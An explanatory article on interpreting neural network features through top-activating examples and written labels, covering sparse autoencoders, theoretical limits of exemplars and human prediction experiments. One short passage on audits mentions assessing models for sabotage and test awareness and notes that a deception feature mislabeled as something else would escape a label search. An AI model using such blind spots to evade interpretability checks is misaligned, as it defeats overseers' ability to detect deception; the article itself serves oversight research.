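# Explaining model features with example inputs or with written labels

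## How a feature is shown through examples and named in words

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing it through layers of units called neurons. For each input, a neuron produces a number called its activation. To find out what a network has learned, researchers look at which inputs raise a neuron's activation. They do the same for directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. A feature is any neuron or direction whose value varies with the input and which someone wants to explain.

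Researchers commonly explain a feature by showing exemplars, inputs on which the feature is strong, or by attaching a label, a short written description such as "legal clauses" or "faces of dogs". With exemplars, the viewer has to work out what the inputs have in common.

### Neurons, directions and sparse autoencoders

Many neurons respond to more than one kind of thing, which makes them harder to show through examples or name in words. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. It also reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network may represent more features than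 it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. The combinations overlap, but they seldom interfere with each other because most features are absent from most inputs.

Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition, as Bricken and colleagues show with a toy case. A single neuron is either on or off, and four equally likely patterns, A to D, are each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts A's word perfectly but gives the other three words equal probability, for an average loss of (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the network always gives two words equal probability, which lowers the loss to ln 2, or about 0.7, so training favors the polysemantic neuron.

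A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding cleaner directions. It is a second network that learns to reproduce the first network's activations by way of a wide hidden layer in which nearly everything is zero. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, write it as follows, for an activation vector $x$:

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^{T}c$$

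The entries of $c$ are the strengths of the features, the rows of $M$ are their directions, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises a poor copy of $x$. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\alpha$ balances the two. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features in this way. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) does the same for a news article classifier that represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as 768 numbers. Its autoencoder has 6,144 features, of which only 8 can be active on any one token.

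The autoencoder's features are easier to interpret than neurons. One of Bricken's co-authors rated both without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that he could not form a hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. However, the features do not always match everyday categories. Cunningham and colleagues found one that fires mostly on apostrophes but misses many of them, because other features fire on the apostrophes in words like "we'll" and "don't".

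An autoencoder numbers its features but doesn't name them. Feature 2,937 in the 4,096-feature set responds to DNA sequences, which the researchers had to find out by looking at text where it was active.

### Making an exemplar display

The standard display takes five steps:

1. Choose a probe dataset, the collection of inputs to search.
2. Run every input through the network and record the feature's activation at each token or each location in the image.
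3. Reduce these to one number per input, usually the maximum, and sort the inputs by it.
4. Keep the top $k$.
5. Mark the token or image region where the feature was active, and often crop away the rest.

Writing $D$ for the probe dataset and $f(x)$ for the feature's activation on input $x$, the top-activating exemplars are the set

$$T_k = S \subset D \ \text{ with } |S| = k \ \text{ and } f(x) \ge f(y) \ \text{ for all } x \in S,\ y \in D \setminus S$$

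A threshold gives a different definition. MILAN, a labelling system for vision models that *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced, represents neuron $i$ by its exemplar set

$$E_i = \{\, x \in X : f_i(x) > \eta_i \,\}$$

where $X$ contains every possible image patch and $\eta_i$ is the threshold. Top-$k$ selection fixes how many exemplars there are, however weak the last of them may be; a threshold fixes how strong an exemplar must be and lets the number vary. In practice the two meet. Nobody can list every image patch, so MILAN keeps the 15 images with the greatest activation, sets $\eta_i$ at the 99th percentile of the neuron's activations, and uses masks to show where in each image the neuron fired.

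The choice of probe dataset affects how many features can be shown through examples. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran 10 million tokens of web text through Google's Gemma 2 9B model and an autoencoder with about 131,000 features. On average, 15% of the features in a layer never fired, so there were no examples to display for them. With a dataset closer to the autoencoder's training data, the share fell to 1%.

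Cropping also has a drawback, because it hides context that users may need. Kerrigan and colleagues gave their display to five PhD students who work on interpretability, and a common request was to see the whole article, not just the few words around the strongest token. Words outside the snippet can influence the activation, so a user who pastes the snippet back into the tool may get a different activation from the one displayed.

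### The top of the range and the rest of it

The top $k$ inputs are a small fraction of those a feature responds to. In Kerrigan and colleagues' news classifier, one feature's strongest examples all concern nuclear weapons, while its weaker ones seem to concern international conflict in general. Another feature's strongest examples suggest that it responds to the Space Shuttle, but it also fires more weakly on "shuttled" in a sentence unrelated to space.

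Bricken and colleagues had noticed the same problem with neurons. Many seem to respond to one thing, but their weaker activations show that they are polysemantic. The researchers therefore divided the range from zero to the maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled from each.

Sampling more widely does not always help. Paulo and colleagues compared labels that a language model wrote from a feature's top examples with labels it wrote from examples across the whole range of its activity. For one feature, the top examples produced a label about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. The wider sample also included "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the label based on it predicted the feature's activity better. For another feature, the top examples showed a clear pattern of food and leftovers, but the model's label from the wider sample was a much worse,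 vague description of prepositions and articles.

Recent work tends to mix the two. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the labelling model receives up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the nonzero activations. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a sample that also includes documents on which the feature does not activate, so that the labeller can compare them with the rest.

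### Other things called example-based explanation

The phrase "example-based explanation" covers several easily confused practices. A top-activating display starts from a feature and involves no particular decision. Much of the older literature, surveyed in *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023), starts from a single input. Suppose a network has classified a photograph as a wolf. One method retrieves the photograph's nearest neighbours, the training photographs most similar to it, often measured by distance between activations in the network's last hidden layer. These show what the network treats as similar. Another method retrieves influential instances, the training items that most shaped the network's parameters and so affected the classification, which need not be the ones that look most like the wolf. Neither method isolates a feature.

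All of these leave the viewer to guess what the examples share. Poché and colleagues note that someone who sees two red, round objects may think the colour matters when the model used the shape. With a written label, a person or a program has already made that guess for the viewer.

### Where labels come from

MILAN learned from labels written by people. For each of about 20,000 neurons from seven vision models, three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk looked at the exemplar set and described what the marked regions had in common. The procedure for text is similar. In *C²R* (2026), annotators read documents in order of activation strength, with the active words highlighted, and sum up the pattern in one sentence of at most 30 words. The sentence must cover every activating word without being too specific or too broad.

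Matching the feature against a fixed list of concepts takes less work. NetDissect, a 2017 system for vision models, uses images with objects, parts and materials already outlined. It compares the regions where a neuron fires with the regions that show each concept, and picks the concept with the best overlap, measured, for instance, as the shared area divided by the combined area. The method can only return concepts on its list. MILAN labelled one neuron "splashes of water", for which NetDissect has no clear equivalent.

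MILAN generates free text, using a model of how people describe exemplar sets. It looks for the description $d$ that maximises

$$\log p(d \mid E_i) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

The first term is high when a person who saw these exemplars would be likely to write $d$. The second lowers the score of phrases that people write about any neuron, which favours specific labels over generic ones. The developers set $\lambda$ to 0.2.

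Free-text labels for language model features are now mostly written by another language model. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) traces this automated labelling to a 2023 OpenAI project in which GPT-4 labelled the neurons of GPT-2 XL. Paulo and colleagues' pipeline is a typical successor. It records activations over the probe dataset, picks 40 activating passages of 32 tokens for each feature, puts brackets around the active tokens and lists their activation strengths. Llama 3.1 70B then reads the passages and writes a short description of the pattern. Finally, a model tries to tell activating from non-activating passages using only the label, and the label is scored on how well the model does.

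Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing labels at 200 US dollars per million features. Scoring the labels can cost far more than writing them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), running the same pipeline on 540 features cost about 5 dollars for the labels and 45 dollars for the scores.

### Most labels depend on the exemplars

All these methods start from a set of inputs that activate the feature. An annotator looks at these examples, NetDissect measures overlap with them, and a language model reads them. A label is therefore usually an interpretation of a display of examples, and if the display is misleading, the label is likely to be misleading in the same way. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that labels made by the standard method describe what the examples have in common and may miss what the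 feature itself represents.

Their alternative shows the labelling model no examples. They add the feature's direction to the model's internal activations and train the model to put the result into words. The method still depends on examples indirectly, because its training and test labels come from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features whose labels are inferred from top-activating text. On a broad sample of features with high-quality labels, the best version agreed with Neuronpedia 56% of the time. This figure is little help in judging which label is right when the two differ.

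A label can also describe what a feature does to the output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation, though the inputs that activate it follow no simple pattern. An experimenter can label such a feature without exemplars by strengthening it and reading what the model writes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) examines a newer method, natural language autoencoders, which put a model's internal state on a given input into words. This is a different task from saying what one feature responds to across many inputs.

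A feature's written label depends on the examples used to produce it. Suppose an image classifier has a feature that responds to parallel light and dark bars, and a researcher who doesn't know this searches 50,000 street photographs. The nine strongest examples all show zebra crossings, with the stripes masked as the region where the feature responds. Three annotators write "zebra crossing", "pedestrian crossings" and "white stripes on a road". A program with "crosswalk" but not "stripes" on its concept list matches the feature to "crosswalk". The masks and the outlined crosswalks share 12,000 pixels out of a combined 30,000, an overlap of 0.4, which is far higher than for any other concept. A language model writes "pedestrian crossings in city streets".

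The five labels nearly agree, but they are all based on the same nine photographs, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears. When the researcher samples from the middle of the range, they find a striped awning, a shirt and a row of railings, and change the label to "parallel light and dark bars".

### Why overseers read them

People who check AI systems read exemplars and labels because a model's outputs do not always reveal what it has learned. MILAN's developers used labels to audit image classifiers and found neurons sensitive to human faces in models trained on photographs with the faces blurred. They also made a classifier more robust by deleting neurons that responded to text in images, because the text had become a misleading cue. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists sparse autoencoder features among the tools the company tried in its alignment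 assessment, which covers such things as sabotage and whether the model can tell that it is being tested.

The two formats suit different stages of that work. A reviewer can quickly search 131,000 labels for "deception" and then check the few dozen matching labels against their features' exemplars, whereas no reviewer can look through the exemplars of all 131,000 features. But the search misses any feature that responds to deception and is mislabeled as something else, such as customer service.

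## What a set of examples can and cannot establish

A reviewer who opens a feature's display sees perhaps nine examples and has to infer how the feature responds to everything else. Many different features could have produced the same nine examples, so the reviewer needs some other basis for deciding which feature this is.

### Functions with the same maximum

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) proves how little one can learn about a function from its extremes. The paper treats a feature as a function $f$ from inputs to activations between 0 and 1. An observer is given the input with the lowest activation, the input with the highest, and both activation values, and must then predict $f(x)$ for new inputs by any method.

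One method takes no insight at all: always guess halfway between the lowest and highest activations. This guess is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem states that no other method can guarantee a smaller error. For any feature $f$ and any method, there is another feature $f'$ with the same extremes for which the method's prediction $\hat{f}$ satisfies

$$\max_x |f'(x) - \hat{f}(x)| \ \ge\ \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}$$

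The proof uses two features whose input is a single number $x$. Both have activation 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 1$. The first stays at 0 until $x = 0.5$ and then climbs steadily to 1. The second climbs to 1 by $x = 0.5$ and stays there. At the midpoint the first is 0 and the second is 1, so the observer can't tell whether the activation there is nearer the top or the bottom of the range, and any prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the features.

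The result holds for neural networks, and even for functions that only increase. It does not hold for straight-line functions of a single number, because two points determine a line. Knowing that a function never changes steeply can also help, because the proof requires that the function be allowed to climb at least twice as steeply as a straight line between its lowest and highest points.

The theorem concerns the true extremes of a function, which researchers usually approximate with synthetic images. Geirhos and colleagues argue that it extends to the most activating images in a dataset, though they don't write out a separate proof. If a display shows the top nine of 50,000 images, a reader can infer only that the other 49,991 score no higher than the ninth. They could all score zero, or they could all score just below the ninth. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity*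 (2017) ranks images by activation and reports that real neurons vary widely, with some responding to almost all of the images and others only to a small subset. Geirhos and colleagues add that someone with access to a network can manipulate displays of either synthetic images or dataset examples.

The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that no method works for every feature, but people's guesses may still suit the features that networks usually learn, and people do predict activations better than chance in experiments. It is an open question how often training produces the worst cases, although the functions in the proof are simple enough for a network to learn. The theorem therefore leaves open whether exemplars mislead people in practice. But it does show that people who predict well are relying on their own assumptions, because the extreme examples alone guarantee nothing better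 than the halfway guess.

### Pointing at instances

Philosophers have described the same problem in learning words. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagines a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit parts" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing at more rabbits doesn't help, because every rabbit has parts and stages. Ludwig Wittgenstein made a related point in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). If someone defines "two" by pointing at two nuts, the learner may take "two" as the name of that pair of nuts, unless they already know that the word stands for a number.

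*Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) describes a child who hears the word "dog" as a Dalmatian called Max runs by. The word might apply to all dogs, all Dalmatians, all spotted things, or all dogs plus the Lone Ranger's horse. Two- and three-year-olds still learn such words from a few examples, because their biases rule out most of the candidates. In studies that the paper reviews, children were more likely to take a new word as the name of a whole object than of a part, and to extend it to things of the same shape than to things of the same colour or texture. They may also prefer categories of medium breadth, such as dogs, to narrower or wider ones, although researchers dispute this.

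Such biases work well for words because speakers share them, but a network may not. If a feature responds to the texture of fur, its exemplars may all be dogs, and a viewer who thinks in whole objects will conclude that it detects dogs. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) gives the example of a neuron whose exemplars show planes in flight. The viewer can't tell whether the neuron detects planes in general or only planes in the sky.

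A neuron may also respond to more than one concept. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, 2016) describes a "grocery store" neuron that responds to both rows of produce and storefronts. The top nine images for such a neuron may show only one of these, as *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) points out, and the viewer would then have no reason to suspect another. Examples that look unrelated might share a subtle visual property, but *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) considers a polysemantic neuron the likelier explanation.

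### The size principle

Even after these biases have done their work, a learner has several plausible meanings left. Xu and Tenenbaum model the choice between them with Bayes' rule. The probability of a hypothesis $h$ after seeing examples $X$ is proportional to its prior plausibility multiplied by the probability of seeing those examples if $h$ is true:

$$p(h \mid X) \propto p(X \mid h)\, p(h)$$

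Suppose someone draws $n$ examples at random from the things that the word covers. If $h$ covers $|h|$ things, including all the examples, then

$$p(X \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^{n}$$

If a hypothesis $h$ leaves out any of the examples, the probability of the examples under $h$ is zero. When two hypotheses both fit, the evidence favours the narrower one by the ratio of their sizes raised to the power $n$, the number of examples. Xu and Tenenbaum call this the size principle. The prior is still essential, because if every possible set of objects were equally plausible beforehand, the best hypothesis would always be the set containing just the examples seen so far, and the learner would never apply the word to anything new.

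Xu and Tenenbaum tested the idea on 22 students, who saw one or three examples of a nonsense word such as "fep" and picked out the other feps from 24 photographs. After one Dalmatian, most students also chose other kinds of dog, but few did after three Dalmatians. Across similar trials with animals, vegetables and vehicles, students chose an average of 76% of these broader matches after one example and 16% after three. Three Dalmatians are consistent with "fep" meaning any dog, but seeing only Dalmatians would then be a suspicious coincidence.

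People don't always apply the size principle. Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, ran 12 experiments with 600 participants and found a large narrowing effect when the one-example trials came first. When the three-example trials came first, the effect disappeared or slightly reversed, perhaps because participants still had the earlier examples in mind. Lewis and Frank also cite earlier studies in which people narrowed their generalisations only if an informed teacher had chosen the examples. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed the principle more often when told that the examples came from the category in question, but still not consistently. If two people see the same examples, one might therefore generalise broadly and the other narrowly.

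### Nine dogs on grass

Suppose all nine of a feature's top-activating exemplars show dogs on grass. The probe dataset has 50,000 photographs, of which 1,000 show dogs and 200 show dogs on grass, so "dogs" covers five times as many images as "dogs on grass". If the nine were a random sample of the images that the feature responds to, the evidence would favour the narrow reading by

$$\left(\frac{1000}{200}\right)^{9} = 5^{9} = 1{,}953{,}125 \ \text{ to } 1$$

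A viewer who initially thought "dogs" 1,000 times more plausible would still end up favouring "dogs on grass" by about 1,950 to 1.

But nobody drew these images at random. A program picked them because they had the highest activations. Suppose the feature is really a dog detector with a slight boost from green:

$$f(x) = d(x) + 0.1\, g(x)$$

Here $d$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how clearly the photograph shows a dog, while $g$ is 1 if there is grass and 0 if there isn't. A dog on a sofa scores at most 1, so any dog on grass with $d$ above 0.9 ranks higher. If at least nine of the 200 grass photographs show a dog that clearly, they fill the display. Yet the feature's activation is almost as high for a clear dog on a sofa (1.0) as for one on grass (1.1).

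A feature that responds only to dogs on grass, with $f(x) = d(x)\,g(x)$, ranks those 200 photographs in the same order and has the same nine exemplars. Both features are certain to produce this display, so the odds from the evidence are 1 to 1, whereas the size principle gave 1.95 million to 1. Seeing the display should therefore not change the viewer's belief about which feature produced it.

If grass had no effect on the feature, and dogs were equally clear on and off it, the chance that all nine exemplars would show dogs on grass would be about one in two million. Something connected with grass therefore raises the activation, but the effect may be tiny, and the grass itself may not be the cause. Perhaps photographs taken on lawns tend to show the whole dog, while sofa cushions hide its legs. Grass would then be a spurious shared attribute, meaning one that the exemplars have in common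 but that doesn't activate the feature.

A larger probe dataset can make this problem worse, because it may contain nine grass photographs with $d$ above 0.99. A boost of only 0.01 would then keep every sofa out of the display.

People can take selection into account when they know about it. In *Selective sampling and inductive inference*, Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019) showed participants 20 small birds that all had "plaxium blood", an invented property. Some participants heard that the researchers had only had time to sample small birds, and others heard that the researchers had sampled only animals that tested positive for plaxium blood. The second group was less willing to believe that other animals had it. This is sensible, because any other animals with plaxium blood could have appeared in their sample. The first group's sample could include only small birds, so the absence of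 other animals meant little. The same pattern appeared in all four experiments. Their model uses each hypothesis to predict only the items that the selection process could have revealed.

Someone who knows that the exemplars were picked for activating the feature is in much the same position as the second group. Top-$k$ selection keeps only the images with the strongest activations, so it leaves out a dog on a sofa with an activation of 1.0 just as it leaves out a motorway with an activation of 0. The absence of dogs on sofas therefore doesn't show that the feature ignores them, although this person would naturally expect some to appear if the feature responded to them. Hayes and colleagues studied a property that animals either have or lack, so applying their result to images picked for activation strength is an extrapolation.

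Explaining how examples were selected may help. In *Changing your mind about the data* (Hayes, Pham and colleagues, 2024), participants adjusted their generalisations even when they saw the sample before learning how it had been selected. They could also replace a false account of the selection with a correct one. However, an earlier study discussed in the paper used unfamiliar items, such as rocks from an invented planet, and found that explanations had much less effect when they came after the sample. Since exemplars are often unfamiliar, a display should probably begin by explaining how they were selected.

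### What contrasting examples add

At least four features would give the same nine photographs of dogs on grass. They differ in how they respond to other images:

| What the feature responds to | Dog on grass | Dog on sofa | Cat on grass | Empty lawn | Motorway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs on grass only | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dogs, slightly more on grass | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Furry animals on grass, slightly more for dogs | 1.1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
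| Grass, slightly more with a dog | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The motorway is a negative example, an image that doesn't activate the feature, but it rules out none of the four candidate features. Most random images that don't activate the feature would be just as uninformative. The other three contrasts are more useful because they stay close to the exemplars and change the animal, the setting or both. If a dog on a sofa has an activation of 1.0, it rules out every candidate except the second. If it scores 0, it is a near miss, an image that closely resembles the exemplars but doesn't activate the feature. It then rules out the second candidate, and a cat on grass can distinguish between the first and third.

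Weaker activating examples can show that a reading of the feature is too narrow, and near misses can show that it is too broad. If a photograph of a half-hidden dog on a sofa had an activation of 0.5, for example, that would show that the feature doesn't need grass. It also helps to count the photographs with an activation above 0.5, because there can be at most 200 for a feature for dogs on grass, but there could be nearly 1,000 for a feature for dogs in general.

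Negative examples also matter more to some viewers than to others. In one experiment, Hayes, Banner and colleagues showed some participants five more animals without plaxium blood, including a crow and a frog. Their model predicted that this would mostly affect people who believed that only small birds had been sampled, because the others had already treated the absence of other animals as evidence. As predicted, the extra animals reduced the difference between the groups.

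A labelling program can use contrasts too. In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023), the positive set contains images that reach at least 80% of a neuron's maximum activation, and the negative set those that reach at most 20%. The program searches for concepts that fit the positive set but not the negative one. For the dog detector, whose maximum is 1.1, the upper cut-off would be 0.88. The positive set would then include clear dogs on sofas, so the label "dogs on grass" would no longer fit the whole set. Images between the two cut-offs belong to neither set, so the program would not use an image of a half-hidden dog that scores 0.5.

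The probe dataset may not contain the contrast needed. If it has no photographs of dogs indoors, searching it won't distinguish the first two features in the table. Natural photographs also differ in several ways at once. For example, a dog on a sofa is usually in dimmer light and closer to the camera than a dog on grass. An experimenter can avoid both problems by editing an exemplar, for instance by covering the grass, and recording how the activation changes.

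Contrasts never reduce the possibilities to a single function, because many functions pass through any finite set of points. How far each measurement reaches depends on how fast the feature can change. If its activation can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance between inputs, then

$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le L\,\lVert x - y \rVert$$

A measurement at $x$ then limits the values the feature can take at every nearby $y$. Nine very similar exemplars tightly constrain the feature in one small neighbourhood, while nine inputs from different parts of the dataset constrain it in nine neighbourhoods. The bound is useful only if $L$ is small and known, which is rarely the case for a neural network.

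### What a label leaves open

A written label is also compatible with many functions, because a label such as "dogs" describes a set of images, while a feature gives every image a number. Even if the label described exactly the 1,000 photographs with activations above some threshold, the feature could rank those photographs in any order. The label would fit just as well if the feature responded twice as strongly to puppies as to adult dogs. Exemplars shown with their activations provide at least some of the feature's values.

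Readers also have to know where a word stops applying. People may disagree about whether wolves, cartoon dogs and soft toys count as dogs. *Deephys* (2023), which describes a tool for inspecting image classifiers, says that one neuron is selective for "hourglass or similar looking objects", so the reader has to decide what looks similar. It also notes that some features are hard to name, though people may pick them up intuitively from the top images. Examples have an advantage for such features, but viewers who can't put the pattern into words will find it hard to notice that they have picked up the wrong one.

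A single label may also not fit a feature's whole range of activations. NetDissect typically uses only the top 0.5% of a neuron's activations. La Rosa and colleagues instead sort all the nonzero activations into clusters, from weak to strong, and find a separate label for each cluster. The labels are logical formulas that join concepts with "and", "or" and "and not". The same neuron can get different formulas at different activation strengths. La Rosa and colleagues warn that adding terms to a formula can artificially raise its overlap score, so a longer formula isn't always a better explanation.

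Labels are easier to prove wrong than exemplars. The label "dogs on grass" implies that a dog on a sofa should produce little or no activation, so one photograph of a dog on a sofa with an activation of 1.0 refutes it. The nine exemplars can't be refuted, because they are the nine images that activate the feature most strongly. A viewer can still draw the wrong conclusion from them, but nobody else can check that conclusion until the viewer states it.

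Words can also express things that a row of similar images can't. The label "Dogs in any setting, slightly stronger on grass" makes it explicit that the setting hardly matters. But a writer could justify that label only after seeing examples of dogs away from grass.

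## Experiments in which people predict a feature's response from example images

A set of example images, such as nine photographs of dogs on grass, can fit many different features, but people may still guess the right one. Since 2020, researchers have tested this by showing people a feature's example images and asking them to predict how it responds to new images. In the early experiments, participants were right in eight or nine out of ten trials. Later work found that they could get some of those trials right without understanding the feature.

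### The forced-choice test

The standard experiment is a forced-choice test, which Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, introduced for this purpose. A trial has four steps:

1. The participant sees nine images that activate a feature strongly on the right of the screen, and nine that activate it least on the left.
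2. Two new photographs, the queries, appear in the middle. One comes from the top of the feature's range and the other from the bottom.
3. The participant picks the query that they think activates the feature more, and gives a confidence rating from 1 to 3.
4. The screen shows which query was correct.

Someone who guesses will be right 50% of the time. Participants never have to say what they think the feature responds to.

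Borowski and colleagues used Inception v1, the image classifier with the neuron for cat faces and car fronts. It was trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Each feature was a channel, a set of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different positions in the image, and its activation was the average over all positions.

The team mainly wanted to evaluate synthetic images, and included natural exemplars only as a simple baseline. A program makes a synthetic image by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the feature's activation is very high. Supporters of the method argued that synthetic images isolate what the feature responds to, whereas photographs also contain other things that happen to appear alongside it.

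In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly in 92% of trials with natural exemplars, the baseline, and in 82% with synthetic images. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with natural exemplars than with synthetic images, and were more often very confident when they were right. Without any reference images, they were close to chance.

A second experiment with 23 participants repeated the comparison and found a larger gap, with 91% accuracy for natural images and 72% for synthetic ones. When participants saw only a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, accuracy was 73% for natural images and about 65% for synthetic ones. Showing nine strongly activating images instead of one raised accuracy, as did adding weakly activating images, and both changes helped more with natural images. People who had worked with this kind of network did no better than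 lay people. Features that researchers had selected as especially interpretable were not significantly easier to predict than random ones.

These samples were small, but the main result has held up in much larger ones. The scores are harder to interpret because Borowski and colleagues deliberately made the task as easy as possible, to estimate an upper limit on how much people could learn from the images. They warned that less extreme queries might give different results. When they looked at the trials, they were often surprised that participants had found the right answer, and they could not explain how participants had done it.

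The comparison with synthetic images applies to one method, published in 2017, and newer methods produce clearer images. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a blinded pilot in which four people and two AI models described sets of four synthetic images for each of 100 sparse autoencoder features. They rated the images from a new method as clearer than those from two older ones. However, the pilot compared synthetic images only with each other, and people can still misunderstand a feature from a clear image.

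### Predicting what happens when part of an image is hidden

A person can recognise that a photograph of a dog's face suits a feature without knowing whether the feature responds to the whole face or just the eyes. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could tell which part of an image mattered. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a feature and covered part of each with a plain square of 90 by 90 pixels. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the feature more strongly.

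The study recruited 323 crowd workers and kept the data of 50 participants in each of five groups. One group saw natural exemplars, another saw synthetic images, and a third saw a mixture of the two. A fourth group saw natural exemplars with everything blurred except the most important patch, and the fifth saw no reference images.

Participants without reference images were right 60% of the time, while the other four groups were right 66% to 68% of the time. The differences among those four groups were not significant. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only one to six percentage points higher than the crowd workers.

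The group without references beat chance because the photographs contain clues. A network trained to recognise objects often responds to the main object, so covering it is likely to lower the activation. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden gave the right answer in 63% of trials, as did always choosing the copy whose square covered the more uniform area, such as blue sky. Exemplars therefore improved accuracy by about seven percentage points over no exemplars, and by about four over either rule, neither of which uses the feature.

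This result is much weaker than the 92% in the forced-choice test, although both studies used the same network. Participants could tell that a photograph resembled the exemplars, but often could not tell which part of it produced the activation. With the dogs on grass, for example, a participant could recognise another dog on a lawn without knowing whether the feature would respond to the dog without the lawn.

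The test itself may explain part of the shortfall. A square of fixed size can hide only some of the relevant part, or hide irrelevant things along with it. In some trials the two copies also differed little in activation, and people tended to do better when the difference was larger. People found one feature that seemed to respond to yellow and black easy, but on most features they performed close to chance or only slightly above it. More natural tests, such as editing the grass out of a photograph, might show a larger benefit from exemplars.

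### Larger networks and an automated version of the test

Networks grew considerably after Inception v1, and there was reason to hope that their features would become easier to understand, because a network with more neurons might not need to give each one several meanings. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the forced-choice test on nine networks, from Inception v1 (also called GoogLeNet), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had trained on about one million images and others on 400 million.

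The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks, and about 30 people judged each feature. Accuracy with natural exemplars was around 80% for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, and the most recent designs were somewhat harder. People again predicted responses more accurately from natural exemplars than from synthetic images on all the networks where the team compared them.

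Testing every unit in GoogLeNet with people would have cost about 25,000 US dollars, so the team released its data to help others automate the test. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) also judged an automated index against human forced-choice scores. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the human participant with a program that compares images.

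The program uses DreamSim, a measure of visual similarity that its developers tuned to human judgements. Let $f(q,e)$ be the similarity of a query $q$ to a reference image $e$. The program first averages this over a set $E$ of $K$ reference images:

$$s(q,E) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{e \in E} f(q,e)$$

It then calculates how much more the query resembles the strong references $E^+$ than the weak ones $E^-$:

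$$\Delta(q) = s(q,E^+) - s(q,E^-)$$

Finally, it turns the difference between the strong query $q^+$ and the weak query $q^-$ into a probability of choosing correctly:

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ controls how quickly $p$ approaches 0 or 1 as the difference between $\Delta(q^+)$ and $\Delta(q^-)$ grows. Suppose the strong query has an average similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, so $\Delta(q^+) = 0.3$. If the weak query's average similarities to the same two sets are 0.35 and 0.45, then $\Delta(q^-) = -0.1$. The difference is positive (0.4), so the program favours the correct answer. A feature's overall score is the average of $p$ over 20 trials.

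Across features, these scores had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy. Random variation in the human data would limit even a perfect measure to about 0.82. In each of two networks, the researchers also used the program to pick 42 features that should be very easy and 42 that should be very hard. The results of 236 people who took the test matched the predictions.

The program only checks which query looks more like which set of references, without identifying what the feature responds to. Because this is enough to predict human accuracy so closely, people may also be matching images by appearance. If so, a high score on the forced-choice test would show that the feature's top images look alike and differ from its bottom images, but not that participants had worked out what the feature responds to.

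The automated test scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, which would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. GoogLeNet had the highest score. Networks that classified ImageNet photographs more accurately tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5, whereas the 2023 comparison of nine networks had found no such relationship for natural exemplars.

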